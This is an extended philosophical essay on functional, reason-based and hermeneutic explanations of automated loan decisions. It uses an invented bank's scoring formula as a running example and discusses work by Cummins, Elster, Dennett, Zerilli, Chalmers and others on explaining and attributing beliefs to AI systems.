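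Official purposes still explain some things. The objective is needed to explain why the bank made those 100 loans, but what the managers hoped for explains why it commissioned a model at all. How the two differ is often the most useful thing to know, as when a health programme uses cost as a proxy for medical need. Sometimes a thing cannot serve its official purpose at all. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa call this a phantom function and give the example of an amulet for warding off ghosts. If the managers asked for an address field so that the bank could trace borrowers, but a count of past moves does not help trace anyone, their purpose explains why the field is on the form but not why the bank has kept it.

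### What a part contributes

A role function is the contribution a part makes to a capacity of the system containing it. Cummins illustrates this with an assembly line, which can produce a finished product because each worker or machine can do one task and the tasks are done in a certain order. A worker's function is whatever we must mention about the worker to explain how the line produces its product, which excludes most of what the worker does and can do.

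By his definition, the function of x in a system s is to do φ, relative to an analysis of s's capacity to do ψ, if x can do φ in s and the analysis adequately explains the capacity to do ψ partly by citing x's capacity to do φ. The invented bank has a capacity to sort applicants by risk. The form collects incomes and addresses, a credit bureau supplies the payment record, the formula combines them, and the threshold turns the result into a yes or a no. In this analysis, the address term has the function of lowering the scores of people who have moved. In an analysis of the bank's capacity to collect debts, the address line on the form would have the function of providing an address for the bank's letters.

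According to Cummins, an analysis of this kind is more interesting when the parts are much simpler than the whole and different in kind from it, and when the explanation depends heavily on how the parts fit together. In his deliberately trivial example, each part of the circulatory system makes its own noise, and together they make the "circulatory noise" of a mammal. Analysing the loan formula by itself is almost as trivial, since it deducts points for moving because one of its three terms does. A neural network is a much better subject, and so is the whole lending operation.

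Consider again the small network's hidden neuron, h, which is missed payments plus address changes minus 1, but never below 0. It makes every bad mark after the first count for more. Someone who looked only at the refused applicant, for whom h is 1, could mistake it for a detector of people who have both moved and missed a payment, but h is also 1 for someone with two missed payments and no move. Finding the neuron's role therefore requires examining its behaviour across many files, including ones that look nothing like the applicant's. Mechanistic interpretability applies the same method to large networks. For Kästner and Crook, a component is anything that serves a specific function, which may be a circuit or a pattern spread over many neurons.

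One can also measure a part's contribution. Suppose the bank tests its formula on 1,000 old loans that it kept out of training. It would have granted 700 of them with the full formula, and 28 of those borrowers defaulted. It would have granted 760 without the address term, and 46 of those borrowers defaulted. So the term excludes 60 people, of whom 18 defaulted and 42 repaid.

The result could be different if the developer retrained the formula without the address field. If past borrowers who moved also tended to miss more payments, training would probably put a heavier weight on missed payments, which would partly make up for the missing address term. This doesn't show that the address term had no function. Cummins points out that his left kidney has the function of removing waste from his blood, even though the right one could do so alone.

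### Training as selection

In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that a thing's function is, roughly, the effect that explains why the thing is there. A role function does not explain this. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) repeats a well-known counterexample to Wright's theory from Christopher Boorse, in which a gas hose leaks and the fumes overcome everyone who comes to mend it. The leak persists because it poisons people, but poisoning people is not its function.

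A scoring model can persist for a similar reason. The bank finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them, so wrongful refusals never appear in the figures managers use to judge the model. The missing evidence helps keep the model in use, but nobody would say that the model is for producing gaps in the evidence.

Wright's successors therefore define a part's selected function as the effect for which it was kept or reproduced in the past. Many Arctic animals have white fur because white-furred ancestors were harder to see and left more offspring, so the function of the fur is concealment. Cummins denied that such a function explains why a part is present. In his view, a mutation changes an organism's genetic plan, and the plan then produces the new structure whether or not it is useful. *Functional Analysis and Etiology* replies that if a mutation is advantageous, the advantage is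 part of why organisms of that kind have the structure now, because it helped the mutation survive and spread. This reply seems right, because the question was why a whole species has a structure, and Cummins's argument is about how the structure first appears in one animal.

Butlin thinks training can give functions to a model's features in much the same way. He requires a system whose features can persist or change. The system must receive inputs from an environment and produce outputs, and feedback must determine which features stay. When a developer trains the loan formula, the weights are the features, the old loans supply the inputs and the feedback, and the outputs are predictions of repayment. The training procedure keeps weights that have the right effects and modifies the others.

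Gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, shows why it is open to dispute whether this is selection. The computer works out how the error would change if a weight changed slightly, then moves the weight a step in the direction that reduces the error. Suppose that in the old loans, movers came out 0.9 below otherwise similar borrowers on the score's scale. Let w be the weight on address changes, and let the error be ½(w + 0.9)², whose slope is w + 0.9. Each step subtracts half the slope from w. Starting from 0, w becomes −0.45, then −0.675, then −0.7875, approaching −0.9.

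Here the computer calculated which way to move a single weight. It did not start with a population of rival weights and eliminate some of them. In evolution, by contrast, mutations occur blindly and the environment sorts them afterwards. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa insist that selection requires variation, but they allow the variation to be deliberate. They also count reinforcement as selection, in which one individual keeps the habits that other people reward and loses the rest.

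Butlin concedes that the analogy with natural selection is imperfect. He relies on Nicholas Shea, who treats natural selection and learning from feedback as two separate ways a feature's effects can stabilise it. This is the better defence, because it doesn't require gradient descent to resemble evolution. It requires only that the weight settles near −0.9 because values near −0.9 keep the error low.

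Still, the bank doesn't need gradient descent. With three weights and a squared error, a developer can get −0.9 directly by solving a few equations. The address term would then have no history of feedback, yet it would be odd if it had a function at one bank and none at another because their developers calculated the weights differently. For a model this small, the developer's purpose is probably the whole explanation. The idea of a selected function is more useful for something like the neuron h. Nobody designed h or had a purpose in mind for it, but it is there because of its effect on the error.

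Selection also establishes less about a weight's function than it may seem to. The weight on moves is there because it reduced the error on the old loans. If people often moved because they had lost their jobs, training does not determine whether the weight is for detecting movers or for detecting the unemployed. A weight can also lose its function. If the recession in which those borrowers lost their jobs is over and the bank has not retrained the model, the weight may remain in the formula only through inertia. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa call such parts vestigial, like the human appendix.

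A model can have functions without having goals. Butlin compares AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games. AlexNet learned from labelled pictures, so the correct label was available after each attempt, and its answer did not affect which picture came next. DQN received only changes in the game score as feedback, and each move affected the situations it met later. It could therefore learn to make a move that gained nothing immediately but led to a position from which it could score. For Butlin, this kind of learning gives a system goals, while AlexNet, like a heart, has only functions. The loan formula is like AlexNet because each old loan came with its correct answer and no prediction affected the next case. One can say that its weights are for reducing error, but not that the model is trying to protect the bank.

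### From organisms to banks

Training explains the weights, but not why a bank goes on using the model. For institutions, the classic analysis is Hempel's, which Cummins sets out in full. Applied to the bank, it runs as follows:

- (a) The bank is functioning adequately in its present market.
- (b) It functions adequately only if it keeps its losses on bad loans low.
- (c) If it used the scoring model, it would keep its losses low.
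- (d) Therefore, it uses the scoring model.

The conclusion doesn't follow. Experienced loan officers, or a rule that every borrower needs a guarantor, might also keep losses low. Hempel called such alternatives functional equivalents. The argument would be valid if (c) said that the bank would keep its losses low *only* if it used the model, but that premise would be false. Ernest Nagel defended the stronger version with the example of chlorophyll, which is, as far as anyone knows, necessary for photosynthesis in green plants. Cummins answers that this does not generalise. Since an artificial pump can replace a heart, one can deduce from the fact that blood circulates at most that something circulates it.

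That is less than Hempel wanted, but it still explains something. A consequence can explain a whole set of possible means, even if chance decides which of them people use. A teacher makes this point about the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe in comments on student papers, collected in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Sociology 915 Interrogations #9* (2004). For example, the need to limit losses explains why a bank that abandons one method of screening borrowers soon adopts another. Why this bank has a scoring model rather than loan officers is a separate question, and the answer may simply be that a model is cheaper.

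Cummins's deeper objection is that even a valid deduction might not be an explanation. One can deduce a building's height from the length of its shadow, but the shadow does not explain why the building is that tall. Low losses are likewise an effect of using the model, so they cannot be what causes its use.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen, who defended functional explanation in *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978), agreed that events cannot be explained by their effects. He proposed that a functional explanation instead cites a fact that held beforehand, namely that the thing being explained *would* have a certain effect. Each such explanation relies on what he called a consequence law, which states that whenever E would bring about F, E occurs. Before a lender adopts scoring, it is already true that scoring would cut its losses, so the explanation does not require an effect to precede its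 cause. One can look for evidence of the law by checking whether the lenders that would gain from scoring adopt it and whether others do not. A small credit union whose manager knows every member, for example, might have little to gain.

Cohen thought that one could establish such a law without knowing how it works. In a passage in the University of Wisconsin–Madison papers, he notes that someone can correctly say that giraffes developed long necks because long necks helped them feed, without being able to say how the usefulness produced the necks. This reasoning is fair for giraffes but riskier for lenders. Suppose consultants sell scoring mainly to large banks, which would also gain most from it. The pattern would fit Cohen's law, but the banks would have adopted scoring because of a sales campaign. Someone asking about a single bank would also need to study other banks for comparison.

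### Elster's conditions and the scoring model

The social theorist Jon Elster thought that functional explanations are too easy to produce and that the only safeguard is to require a mechanism. He started from the sociologist Robert Merton's distinction between manifest functions, which the participants intend and recognise, and latent functions, which they do not. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa quote his five conditions for explaining a practice X by its function F for a group Z. F must be an effect of X and must benefit Z. The people who produce X must not intend F, and the members of Z must not recognise F, or at least not that X causes it. F must also maintain X through a causal feedback loop that passes through Z.

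Suppose X is the bank's continued use of the scoring model. Lower defaults cannot serve as F, because the managers bought the model to reduce defaults. For Elster, an explanation that refers to effects the managers anticipated is intentional, whereas a functional explanation refers to effects that actually occur, whether or not anyone foresaw them.

A better candidate is protection from blame. Let Z be the staff in the branches:

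1. Staff who follow the score do not have to defend refusals as their own, so protection from blame is an effect of using the model.
2. It benefits them, because they have fewer arguments with customers and fewer reprimands over bad loans.
3. The managers did not intend it. They wanted fewer defaults.
4. The staff do not recognise it. They think that customers have become more reasonable.
5. Because following the score is comfortable, the staff rarely overrule it. The managers see how rarely this happens, conclude that the model is accurate, and renew the contract.

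With all five in place, the bank keeps the model partly because it protects the bank's staff, and would keep it even if it predicted defaults no better than the loan officers did.

The fourth condition is hard to believe, since someone in some branch would surely notice. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa call the third and fourth conditions an enormous mistake. They argue that the consequences of a recurrent practice are extremely rarely both unintended and unrecognised by everyone involved. Requiring this also protects bad explanations from refutation, because a benefit nobody knows about is hard to disprove. If the staff did notice, and quietly supported the model for that reason, the explanation would be no worse, though it would not be functional by Elster's definition.

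The fifth condition is worth keeping because it separates a functional explanation from a claim about effects. In one of the University of Wisconsin–Madison papers, a student offers as a functional explanation the finding that children who eat breakfast do better at school. The teacher replies that this only describes an effect of breakfast. A functional explanation would have to say that children eat breakfast *because* it improves their schoolwork, and show how the better results lead to more breakfasts. Likewise, a survey showing that branch staff feel less exposed to blame would support the first two conditions, but not the fifth. The fifth also requires evidence on whether staff with more protection overrule the score less often, and whether the managers would have renewed the contract without this protection. If they would have, protecting the staff is a side effect and does not explain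 why the bank relies on the model.

Elster did accept competition between firms as one social process that works like natural selection. If lenders with an address deduction lose less money, they may grow while others close, and the deduction will become common even if no manager knows why it helps. But markets and regulators also reward the appearance of efficiency. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa cite research showing that organisations often adopt new procedures for their legitimacy, which makes it easier to deal with other organisations and win contracts. A bank might keep its scoring model because investors expect a modern bank to have one. The model's function would then be to reassure investors, and the bank might keep it long after it had stopped preventing defaults.

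### The system's job in an organisation

*Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI* (Yao, 2021) comes closest to an account of social function in the explainable AI literature. Yao starts from the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels for analysing anything that processes information. From top to bottom, these are the problem it solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical or technical means of carrying out that procedure. Yao adds a fourth level, the social role that the system fills. This level is necessary for analysing a model that affects people's lives, but not for analysing a computer-controlled character in a video game.

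Yao distinguishes four kinds of explanation. Diagnostic-explanations identify the mechanisms behind a particular output. Expectation-explanations describe how a model generally behaves. Explication-explanations make an output understandable to a particular person. Role-explanations place the model in its social context and justify its use there.

Suppose a patient has received the wrong prescription. Knowing that the prescriber is a trained doctor is enough to establish that they were allowed to prescribe drugs, but not whether they misjudged the case or a diagnostic instrument was faulty. Similarly, an applicant given a Role-explanation of the loan system would learn whether the score is advice or a final decision, who may overrule it, and who checks it. (The European Union's AI Act also deals with explaining a system's role in a decision.) The applicant would not learn that the employee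 had typed in the wrong number of missed payments. Yao accepts this limitation and says that Role-explanations may depend on the other kinds, since one cannot judge whether a model suits its job without knowing how it behaves.

Role-explanations are only partly functional explanations in the sense that concerned Hempel and Elster. Yao introduces them to answer whether an organisation *should* give a model a certain job, and includes human review and regulation among the ways of making the model fit that job. Elster was asking why an organisation *does* give a practice its place. A model's intended role can differ from its role in practice. In the example of the branch staff, the bank's rules may present the score as advice to an employee who makes the final decision, while in practice employees almost never overrule it, so a Role-explanation based on the rules would describe a safeguard that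 barely exists.

### A functional explanation of the refusal

It is now possible to write out a functional explanation of the refused loan:

1. The bank can go on lending only if it keeps its losses on defaults low.
2. Refusing everyone who scores below 0.9, with a deduction of 0.9 for each recent move, produces fewer defaults than the same rule without the deduction.
3. The bank keeps the deduction because of this effect. Its managers compare defaults with a target every year and would change the formula if the deduction stopped helping.
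4. The applicant, with an income of 40,000, one missed payment and one recent move, scores 0.1.
5. The bank therefore refused the loan.

This version avoids the problem of functional equivalents because it does not try to derive the deduction from the bank's need to limit losses. The third line supplies the link, and it would be false if the managers never looked at the figures. Because the managers are aware of the effect, Elster would call the explanation intentional. But it still explains the deduction by its effect, and it requires the deduction to actually have that effect, whereas an explanation based on the managers' original hopes does not.

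The first three lines describe a function that covers all the bank's decisions, so they would be the same in every letter it sends, including letters of approval. They therefore cannot explain why the bank refused this applicant and not their neighbour. Only the fourth line explains that, and it is ordinary causal information. But the applicant in the example had already seen the formula and was asking what moving house has to do with repaying a loan. Only the first three lines help with that question.

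The function also gives the applicant a standard for judging a single decision. On the figures above, the deduction kept out 42 people who repaid and 18 who did not. An applicant who would have repaid can accept the explanation and still say that the deduction did not serve its purpose in their case. The explanation remains correct, because a deduction can be there to prevent defaults even if it also keeps out some people who would have repaid. An applicant who knows what the deduction is for can also look for functional equivalents. A guarantor, for example, might protect the bank against default just as well as a settled address would.

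### Páez's case against functional understanding

Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that functional understanding is too limited an aim for the field. He takes the term from the psychologists Tania Lombrozo and Daniel Wilkenfeld. A mechanistic explanation of why an alarm clock beeps is that a circuit has closed, while a functional explanation is that its owner set it to wake her. People seem to find functional reasoning easier. In research by Lombrozo and Nicholas Gwynne, they were also more likely to generalise a property they understood functionally. Someone who understands a model functionally may therefore readily assume that similar inputs will get similar outputs.

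Páez makes four objections to relying on functional understanding alone. Users trust the model like an oracle, without knowing why it does what it does. They cannot tell whether the patterns it has found will last or held only in past data, a problem known as dataset shift. Designers may fit functional explanations to what users want to hear, which makes them simple and misleading. And when a decision does unexpected harm, knowing only the model's past accuracy is not enough to settle who is to blame. Páez makes an exception for uses such as book recommendations, where finding the mechanism isn't worth the effort.

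Most of these complaints are not about purpose. Páez's examples of functional explanation are the attribution tool LIME and saliency maps, which cover parts of an image to find out which parts the output depends on. These methods are "functional" in the mathematical sense because they describe how outputs vary with inputs, but they can't show what a model is for. In his fourth complaint, Páez allows the investigator only a record of past accuracy, which doesn't explain a model's purpose either.

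Knowing a function in the senses set out above would help with two of the problems Páez raises. Someone who knows that the weight on moves exists because it reduced the error on loans from a recession has reason to expect trouble when the recession ends. Calling a decision an error also requires knowing what the system was supposed to do. Páez himself reports that functional understanding, unlike mechanistic understanding, has this normative element.

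Páez is right that a system's purpose isn't enough to explain its behavior. Knowing what an alarm clock is for doesn't explain why it went off at three in the morning. To find out, one has to check the settings or open the case. Kästner and Crook also use the phrase "functional understanding", but they mean knowing how a network's parts work together, and they argue that safety requires it. They imagine an airport scanning for weapons with an image model that, like CLIP, can be fooled by written labels. A correct account of what the scanner is for would not reveal this weakness. The two papers therefore disagree less than their vocabulary suggests, since what Páez finds missing from purely functional methods is largely what Kästner and Crook want researchers to look for.

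The complaint about misleading simplicity is harder to answer. If the bank writes only that its system "helps us to lend responsibly", the applicant learns only what any other bank would also claim. The applicant could challenge the deduction for moving on specific grounds if the bank wrote that it kept out 18 borrowers who defaulted and 42 who repaid.

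## Explanation by reasons and goals

Suppose an employee had refused the loan without using a model. The employee might tell the applicant, "I thought we would have trouble finding you if you stopped paying, and I have to keep our losses down." This is a reason explanation, which explains behaviour by the beliefs, goals or considerations that make it sensible. Some philosophers think we can explain an algorithmic decision in much the same way, even if a scoring model has no beliefs.

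### Reasons and mere causes

According to the psychologist Bertram Malle, people explain intentional behaviour differently from other behaviour. If the employee misreads a 1 on the form as a 7, we look for a cause, such as tiredness. If she refuses a loan on purpose, we usually want her reasons, meaning the beliefs and desires in light of which she decided. Tiredness may have made her stricter, but it was not a consideration that, in her eyes, counted against the loan. (The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that reasons are causes too, but they would still differ from tiredness in this respect.)

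Malle also describes explanations that cite the background to someone's reasons. For example, the employee may have started work in a recession, when many borrowers who moved stopped paying. Tracing a model's output to its training data resembles this kind of explanation, except that the model may not have reasons.

Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) brought Malle's work to the attention of AI researchers. Miller argued that anyone building systems that explain themselves to people should start from how people explain decisions to each other. He cited Maartje de Graaf and Malle's argument that people will expect explanations from artificial agents in the terms they use for human behaviour, because they attribute human traits to these agents. But people could expect such explanations even if none of them were true of the system.

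### Three stances towards a refusal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a way to use these terms without first settling whether a machine has a mind. He described three strategies, or stances, for predicting and explaining what something does. For the refused loan, they work as follows:

- From the physical stance, one uses the laws of physics and the thing's physical make-up. Someone who knew the state of every circuit in the bank's computer could work out that the screen would show 0.1. This strategy applies to everything but is seldom practical.
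- From the design stance, one ignores the materials and assumes that the thing works as its designers planned. The formula deducts 1.0 for the missed payment and 0.9 for the move, and the result is below the threshold.
- From the intentional stance, one treats the thing as a rational agent and predicts that it will do whatever makes sense given its beliefs and desires. The system wants to lend to people who will repay. It believes that people who move or miss payments repay less often, and that this applicant has done both, so it refuses.

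Dennett's favourite example was a computer that plays chess. To predict its next move, one can rank the legal moves from wisest to most foolish and expect one near the top. This is far easier than working through millions of lines of code. He did not recommend the intentional stance for simple devices such as alarm clocks. The loan formula has only three terms, which makes it closer to an alarm clock than to a chess program, and the design stance is just as quick and more accurate. The intentional stance can even mislead. A sensible lender who learned that the applicant had moved for a better job would probably think better of them, but the formula has no field for why someone moved.

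### Zerilli's defence of short explanations

In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli (2022) uses Dennett's intentional stance to answer the common complaint that explainable AI gives incomplete explanations that do not match how the model works. He argues that an explanation in terms of beliefs and desires, or something like them, is often enough for judging whether a decision is justified, as long as the explanation tracks the system's behaviour.

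Zerilli starts from the view that when a neural network takes over a person's job, it should initially be held to the same standard of explanation as the person, although special features of the machine might justify a stricter one. Brains are at least as hard to interpret as neural networks, yet if a council bans tall buildings, nobody demands brain scans of the members who voted for the ban. It is enough to know that they wanted to preserve local recreational facilities and thought the ban was necessary to do so.

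Zerilli also defends short, predictive explanations without relying on the comparison with people. Explanations should be short so that the person affected can understand the decision. They should be predictive because, if certain considerations really led to one decision, they should help us predict others. The predictions must be much better than chance, and at least as good as those we could make from the reasons people give for their own decisions, though Zerilli admits that it may be impossible to measure how good those are. Prediction alone is not enough, since someone could run a copy of the system and predict every output without understanding any of them.

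The loan formula illustrates how an explanation can predict a system's decisions without describing how the system makes them. If each missed payment and each recent move counts as one bad mark, someone could say of applicants who earn at least 38,000 but less than 54,000, "The system thinks that one bad mark is forgivable and two are not." This predicts every decision in that income range correctly, because applicants with one mark never need more than 38,000 to pass, and those with two always need at least 54,000. Yet the formula does not count marks, and it gives a missed payment slightly more weight than a move. The explanation also fails outside that range, since an applicant with two marks and an income of 60,000 gets the loan.

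Zerilli applies the intentional stance to a network that estimates whether prisoners seeking parole will reoffend. He treats its 80 inputs as beliefs about the prisoner and the patterns it learned in training as general beliefs about crime. Its goal, to assign a risk score, is trivial by comparison, but he thinks we still need it to predict what the network will do. For example, a parole officer's beliefs about reoffending would not predict his decisions if he were secretly helping a friend. If the network associated Hispanic heritage with criminality, knowing that one belief would be enough to challenge a high score in court.

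Zerilli cites a 2018 study by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of a risk tool that used 137 variables to show that a few beliefs can be enough. He says one can predict the tool's behaviour from a person's age and number of past convictions. But Dressel and Farid found that a simple model with those two variables predicted *reoffending* about as accurately as the tool did. Equal accuracy does not mean that one model predicts the other's output, because two models that are each right about 65 people in 100 could disagree about as many as 70 of them.

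Zerilli's example of wolves and huskies is more convincing. The attribution tool LIME showed that an image classifier was using snow to distinguish the two, because the wolves in its training pictures generally stood in snow. In intentional terms, the classifier believed that snow indicates a wolf. Anyone who knows what a wolf is can reject this as a bad reason without knowing anything about the network's layers. Zerilli calls such explanations "justifying" only in the sense that they let someone with the relevant knowledge assess the decision, and here the assessment is unfavourable.

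He accepts that some situations call for a deeper explanation. Engineers must look inside a system to repair or improve it, and a short explanation that predicts badly is useless. He also suggests that we should expect deeper explanations from simpler systems, whose outputs hardly resemble decisions. By that rule, the bank should disclose its whole formula. Halina (2023), in *Intentional and mechanistic explanation in the context of AI*, similarly concludes that neither kind of explanation fits every case of AI in science.

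The hardest case for Zerilli is a belief that looks absurd but might be right. A medical system could find that pneumonia patients with asthma are more likely to recover, probably because doctors treat them more aggressively. Someone who knew only that the system "believes asthma patients are at low risk" could not tell whether it would be safe to send them home. Inspecting the network would not help either, because the missing fact is how hospitals treat these patients. The same problem arises with the belief that people who move are bad risks, since the formula does not reveal whether moving itself makes default more likely.

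### Unearned empathy

In *The Explainability Turn*, the digital humanities scholar David Berry (2020) worries that explanations by goals can feel better than they are. People know from their own lives what it is like to have a purpose, so explaining something by its goals can make them feel that they really understand it. Berry sees a great temptation to explain AI systems this way and to create a sense of "empathetic understanding", as if the systems had personalities.

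Suppose the bank's letter said, "Our system was concerned about your recent move." The applicant might imagine that something had considered their circumstances and reluctantly decided against them, when the computer had only subtracted 0.9, as it does for every recent move. Berry offers no experiment, but he points out a problem that Zerilli's criteria miss, since the letter could be brief and help the applicant predict other refusals while still creating a false impression. "We treat a recent move as a sign of risk" would support the same predictions and attribute the attitude to people, who are capable of holding it.

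### Can a formula have reasons?

Zerilli applies words like "belief" to machines by analogy, for whatever plays the same role in predicting a machine that beliefs play in predicting a person. This is his reply to the objection that explanations citing a weighted sum's beliefs are false because it does not believe anything. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, similarly extends the category of propositional attitudes, which are attitudes such as belief and desire towards a claim like "it is hot outside". He proposes a broader category of "generalized" attitudes that do not require a mind. Even a thermostat could have them, because it represents the room as being at 60 degrees and aims for 70.

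This answers the objection, but if a thermostat qualifies, then "the formula believes that movers are risky" means little more than "the formula deducts points for moving".

Chalmers has a better argument for keeping the vocabulary: it separates what a system represents from what it aims at. As he says, believing that lenders often refuse members of some group is very different from having those refusals as a goal. Suppose two models contain the same accurate information about whom a bank's employees used to refuse, but a developer trained one to predict repayment and the other to reproduce the employees' decisions. Only the second succeeds by refusing the same people.

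Even if we allow such attitudes, different combinations of them can fit the same behaviour. With the earlier figures of 500 earned on a repaid loan and 5,000 lost on a default, a lender should lend whenever the odds of default are below 1 to 10. Suppose the system acts like this lender. A second lender thinks the odds are half as high for every applicant but counts a default as a loss of 10,000. This lender should lend whenever the odds it estimates are below 1 to 20, so it makes exactly the same decisions. No record of approvals and refusals could show which lender the system resembles. The applicant would still want to know, because evidence about repayment might prove the first lender wrong, while the second might be right about the borrowers but too cautious.

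Looking beyond behaviour can help narrow the choice. Chalmers contrasts Davidson, who sought to work out people's beliefs from their behaviour, with the philosopher David Lewis, who allowed himself every physical fact about the person. Researchers can know nearly everything about an AI system's weights, internal activity and history. In the bank's case, they can read the training objective and compare the model's predicted default rates with the actual ones.

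An explanation can also give a good reason for a decision that was not the model's reason. If most people who moved recently are under 30, "The system thinks that young people are bad risks" will predict many refusals, even though the formula ignores age. Zerilli discusses a similar explanation, which attributes a risk tool's scores to race when the tool uses criminal history and age, both of which correlate with race. He considers this explanation somewhat misleading but still valuable if it predicts the scores well. That seems too generous if we want to know what the system responded to. Woodward's stricter test is to see what happens when someone changes the file. The explanation about bad marks passes this test within its income range, but the one about youth does not.

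### Taylor's case for judging outcomes

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, doubts that opaque systems can supply the reasons that ethics seems to demand. She starts from what people want explanations for, such as checking that a decision was fair, changing what they can about their own situation, and judging whether a system harms society. Sometimes naming a factor that made a difference is enough. For example, someone denied a mortgage for lack of a long-term loan history can start building one.

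But the same person may ask why loan history matters. It could be a sign that someone uses credit responsibly, or it could matter only because it goes with being well off, which would be less fair and might entrench inequality. Taylor argues that to find out, we need a reason explanation, meaning one that cites the decision-maker's own motivations. This is also a difficulty for Zerilli, because "The system believes that people without a loan history are bad risks" is brief and predicts well but does not settle whether the refusal was fair.

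With an opaque system, it may be impossible to identify even the factors that made a difference. Taylor also questions whether it makes sense to ask an automated system for its reasons, and compares this to asking a cloud why it rained on us. The company behind the system may have reasons, but it often keeps them secret. A right to such explanations would expose institutions to far more scrutiny than bank managers faced, so the case for it would have to be very strong.

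Taylor therefore recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes. If a system consistently favours the rich, she thinks we can act on that without tracing how it does so. The deduction for moving would have excluded 42 of the bank's past borrowers who repaid. If 35 of them had recently immigrated, a regulator could object without asking about anyone's motives.

But an applicant cannot learn from such figures what to do next, and Taylor admits that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes would protect people's autonomy. She may also be giving up on explanation too early. A lender could test whether loan history is only a sign of wealth by comparing repayment among equally wealthy borrowers with and without a loan history. This test would not require the model to have motivations. The lender's managers would still have to explain why they accept a factor that favours the rich, but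 they are people who can be asked, and their secrecy is a reason to press them harder.

### When the decision-maker can state reasons

A language model, unlike a scoring formula, can write "I refused because...". Suppose the bank gave the applicant's file to such a model and asked for a decision and a letter explaining it. The letter might be a rationalisation, and Chalmers cites evidence that models often give false accounts of why they produced an answer. The model may also have no beliefs or goals to report.

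*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) surveys positions ranging from the view that attributing beliefs to these models is a category error to Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever's view that models literally have them. Cappelen and Dever argue that we are right to say that a model answers questions, and that answering a question requires beliefs and intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reply in effect that models lack the intentions their words would need to mean anything. If so, the letter states no reason, good or bad. *AI and World Models* (2026) also denies that language models contain beliefs, and argues that the intentional stance misleads users. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) uses Dennett's work to argue nearly the opposite, that if treating a system as an agent is useful, this is at least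 good evidence that it is one.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein find much better evidence for representations than for goals. For example, researchers studied a model trained only on lists of Othello moves and could tell from its internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. Goals are harder to establish because a user's prompt sets an agent's objectives, while its training may favor others. Setting objectives in a prompt could be an advantage in loan decisions, since the bank's instructions would be a written record of the goal the model was supposed to pursue.

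Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether attributing beliefs helps to predict what models do. If a model believes something to a certain degree, that one number should account for many different answers. They took 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social-science experiments. For each case they put 16 questions to the model, asking for probabilities, ratings, decisions and bets. They inferred a degree of belief, z, from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For yes-or-no decisions they assumed that

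logit(probability of yes) = α + β × logit(z), with β above 0

where logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p). Under this assumption, a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. For the most capable models, the predictions put answers in the right order about 80 to 95% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Weaker models were much less predictable.

Smolin and Wilder also presented the same choice in different ways. Someone told to say yes whenever the probability is above one third should also accept a bet that wins two points if the event happens and loses one if it does not. Weaker models often bet only at a higher probability, but this inconsistency largely disappeared in the strongest models. Stating the stakes helps with the problem of the two lenders, because if the model follows the instructions, only its belief has to be inferred. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic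 could agree with all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs. They tested only single decisions about yes-or-no questions, so they did not show that models have stable goals of their own.

A model's beliefs may not last long. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that a change of context easily changes what a model believes, and that models often treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. This can make their beliefs harder to identify than those of people or animals. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case five times, then asked for several probability estimates after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the estimates depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them.

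"The model thought there was a 15% chance of default" could be a good explanation of a loan refusal, but only if it describes the run that produced the refusal. If the applicant asks the model for its reasons a week later and the bank has not kept the original reasoning, the answer will come from a new run, which may start from a different estimate. Even a correct figure for the original run would not explain where the 15% came from. Chalmers hopes that researchers will eventually log a system's reasons by linking each belief to the earlier ones that helped produce it. Such a log might show that the model inferred "this person is unreliable" from "this person has moved", and the applicant could then question that inference.

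## Hermeneutic explanation: what a decision means

Inferring that someone is unreliable because they have moved requires some idea of what moving house means, and the bank and the applicant may have different ideas. A hermeneutic explanation of the refused loan would describe what lenders think a change of address indicates, why this bank asks about it, and what the refusal means to someone who moved to be closer to work.

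### Reading the part through the whole

Interpreters move back and forth between part and whole, a process called the hermeneutic circle. According to Mantzavinos, the philologist Friedrich Ast was probably the first to draw attention to it, in 1808. In *Computational Hermeneutics*, Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues (2026) give the example of a reader who forms an idea of what a whole poem means, uses it to make sense of the imagery in one line, and then revises the idea to fit that line.

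The same method works on a loan form. Suppose an interpreter wants to know why the bank asks about recent address changes. The bank might want to trace debtors, check identities, or judge how settled a person's life is. The instructions for branch staff also require them to note how long applicants have held their jobs, which favours the third reading. If the bank cares about settled lives, its question about missed payments may also be about character rather than money. The interpreter can then check how staff treat payments that someone missed while in hospital. Ignoring them would fit this reading, since illness doesn't reflect on a person's character. If staff count them like any other missed payments, the interpreter has to reconsider the reading.

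Mantzavinos describes the hermeneutic circle as a search that begins when someone does not immediately understand an expression. This is not circular reasoning, because it does not involve proving a statement by assuming it. Mantzavinos also cites the philosopher Wolfgang Stegmüller, who used examples from astronomy and literature to show that in both fields it is hard to separate facts from the background knowledge needed to recognise them.

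In *Truth and Method* (1960), Hans-Georg Gadamer emphasised that readers bring expectations from their own time and tradition to a text. Without any expectations, they could not begin to understand it, and they make progress by discovering where those expectations fail. Gadamer called the result a "fusion of horizons", where a horizon is everything a person can see from where they stand. A loan officer who has lived in one house for thirty years and an applicant who has lived in five cities would start with different ideas of what a move means, and each could learn from the other.

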